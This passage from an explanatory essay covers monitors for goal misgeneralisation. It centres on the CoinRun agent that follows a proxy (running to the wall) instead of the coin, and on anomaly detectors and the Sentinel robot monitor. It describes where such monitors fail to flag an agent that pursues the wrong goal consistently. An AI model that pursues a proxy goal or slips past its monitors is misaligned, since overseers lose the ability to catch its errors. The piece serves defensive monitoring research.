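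On average, the main detectors did about as well on questions where the correct and faulty rules gave the same answer as on those where the answers differed. This suggests that the detectors respond to how the model is working, not to its mistakes. Such a detector could give a warning before harm occurs, but it could also raise an alarm when the answer is right.

A more basic problem with using this method for the moved coin is that the CoinRun agent follows the same proxy in training and afterwards. The quirky models switch from one rule to another, and the detector has examples of the normal rule to compare against. If the CoinRun agent runs past the coin by the same internal process that took it to the wall in every training level, that process isn't anomalous. A detector might still react to a missing coin feature at the wall, but the failure needn't involve an unusual internal process.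 The method is better suited to a system that pursues the intended goal during training and later switches to something else.

### A task described in words

A written description can distinguish goals that always coincided in training. The two designers with identical levels could write "collect the coin" and "reach the end of the level". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, has learned about coins and walls from many other sources where they appear separately. A monitor built on this model could therefore raise an alarm for one designer but not for the other.

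*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presents a robot monitor of this kind, called Sentinel. It combines two detectors because robots fail in different ways. One detects erratic behaviour from changes in the robot's planned actions over time. The other uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is consistently taking actions that don't solve its task. Running past the coin is the second kind of failure, since the agent acts consistently but doesn't achieve what the designer wanted.

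This monitor can compare the agent's behaviour with the description and ignore a stray feature as long as the agent still heads for the coin. Unlike a detector given only the goal, it can do this without information about which of the 19 other features the agent is following. It also doesn't need recordings of failures to identify the goal.

Later comparisons provide little evidence about how well this works, because they mostly tested Sentinel's check on planned actions. Xu and colleagues left out the vision-language model to keep the monitor fast enough for real-time use. Even the action check alone took 1.45 seconds per step with 256 sampled plans, compared with about 0.04 seconds for Xu and colleagues' own score. *SAFE* and Huang and colleagues also compared their detectors only with versions of the action check. The vision-language model is the part that would matter most for an agent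 that runs smoothly towards the wrong goal.

Sentinel detects failures as they occur and doesn't aim to predict them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which presents the monitor again, lists this as a limitation. It adds that the two categories may not cover every failure, and that guarantees on detecting failures would require data from both successful and unsuccessful runs. A slightly late alarm could still be useful in CoinRun, as with requests for help at the end wall, but not if a robot had just dropped something fragile.

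The description must also distinguish the intended goal from whatever correlated with it in training. "Finish the level" could mean reaching the wall or collecting the coin, so it keeps the original ambiguity. The vision-language model has to find a coin that covers only a few pixels, and it needs earlier frames once the coin is out of view. It may also have learned proxies of its own, such as associating the end of a level with success in platform games. One could test for this before deployment by giving the monitor the same recording of a missed coin twice, once with each designer's description. It should raise an alarm for "collect the coin" but not for "reach the end of the level".
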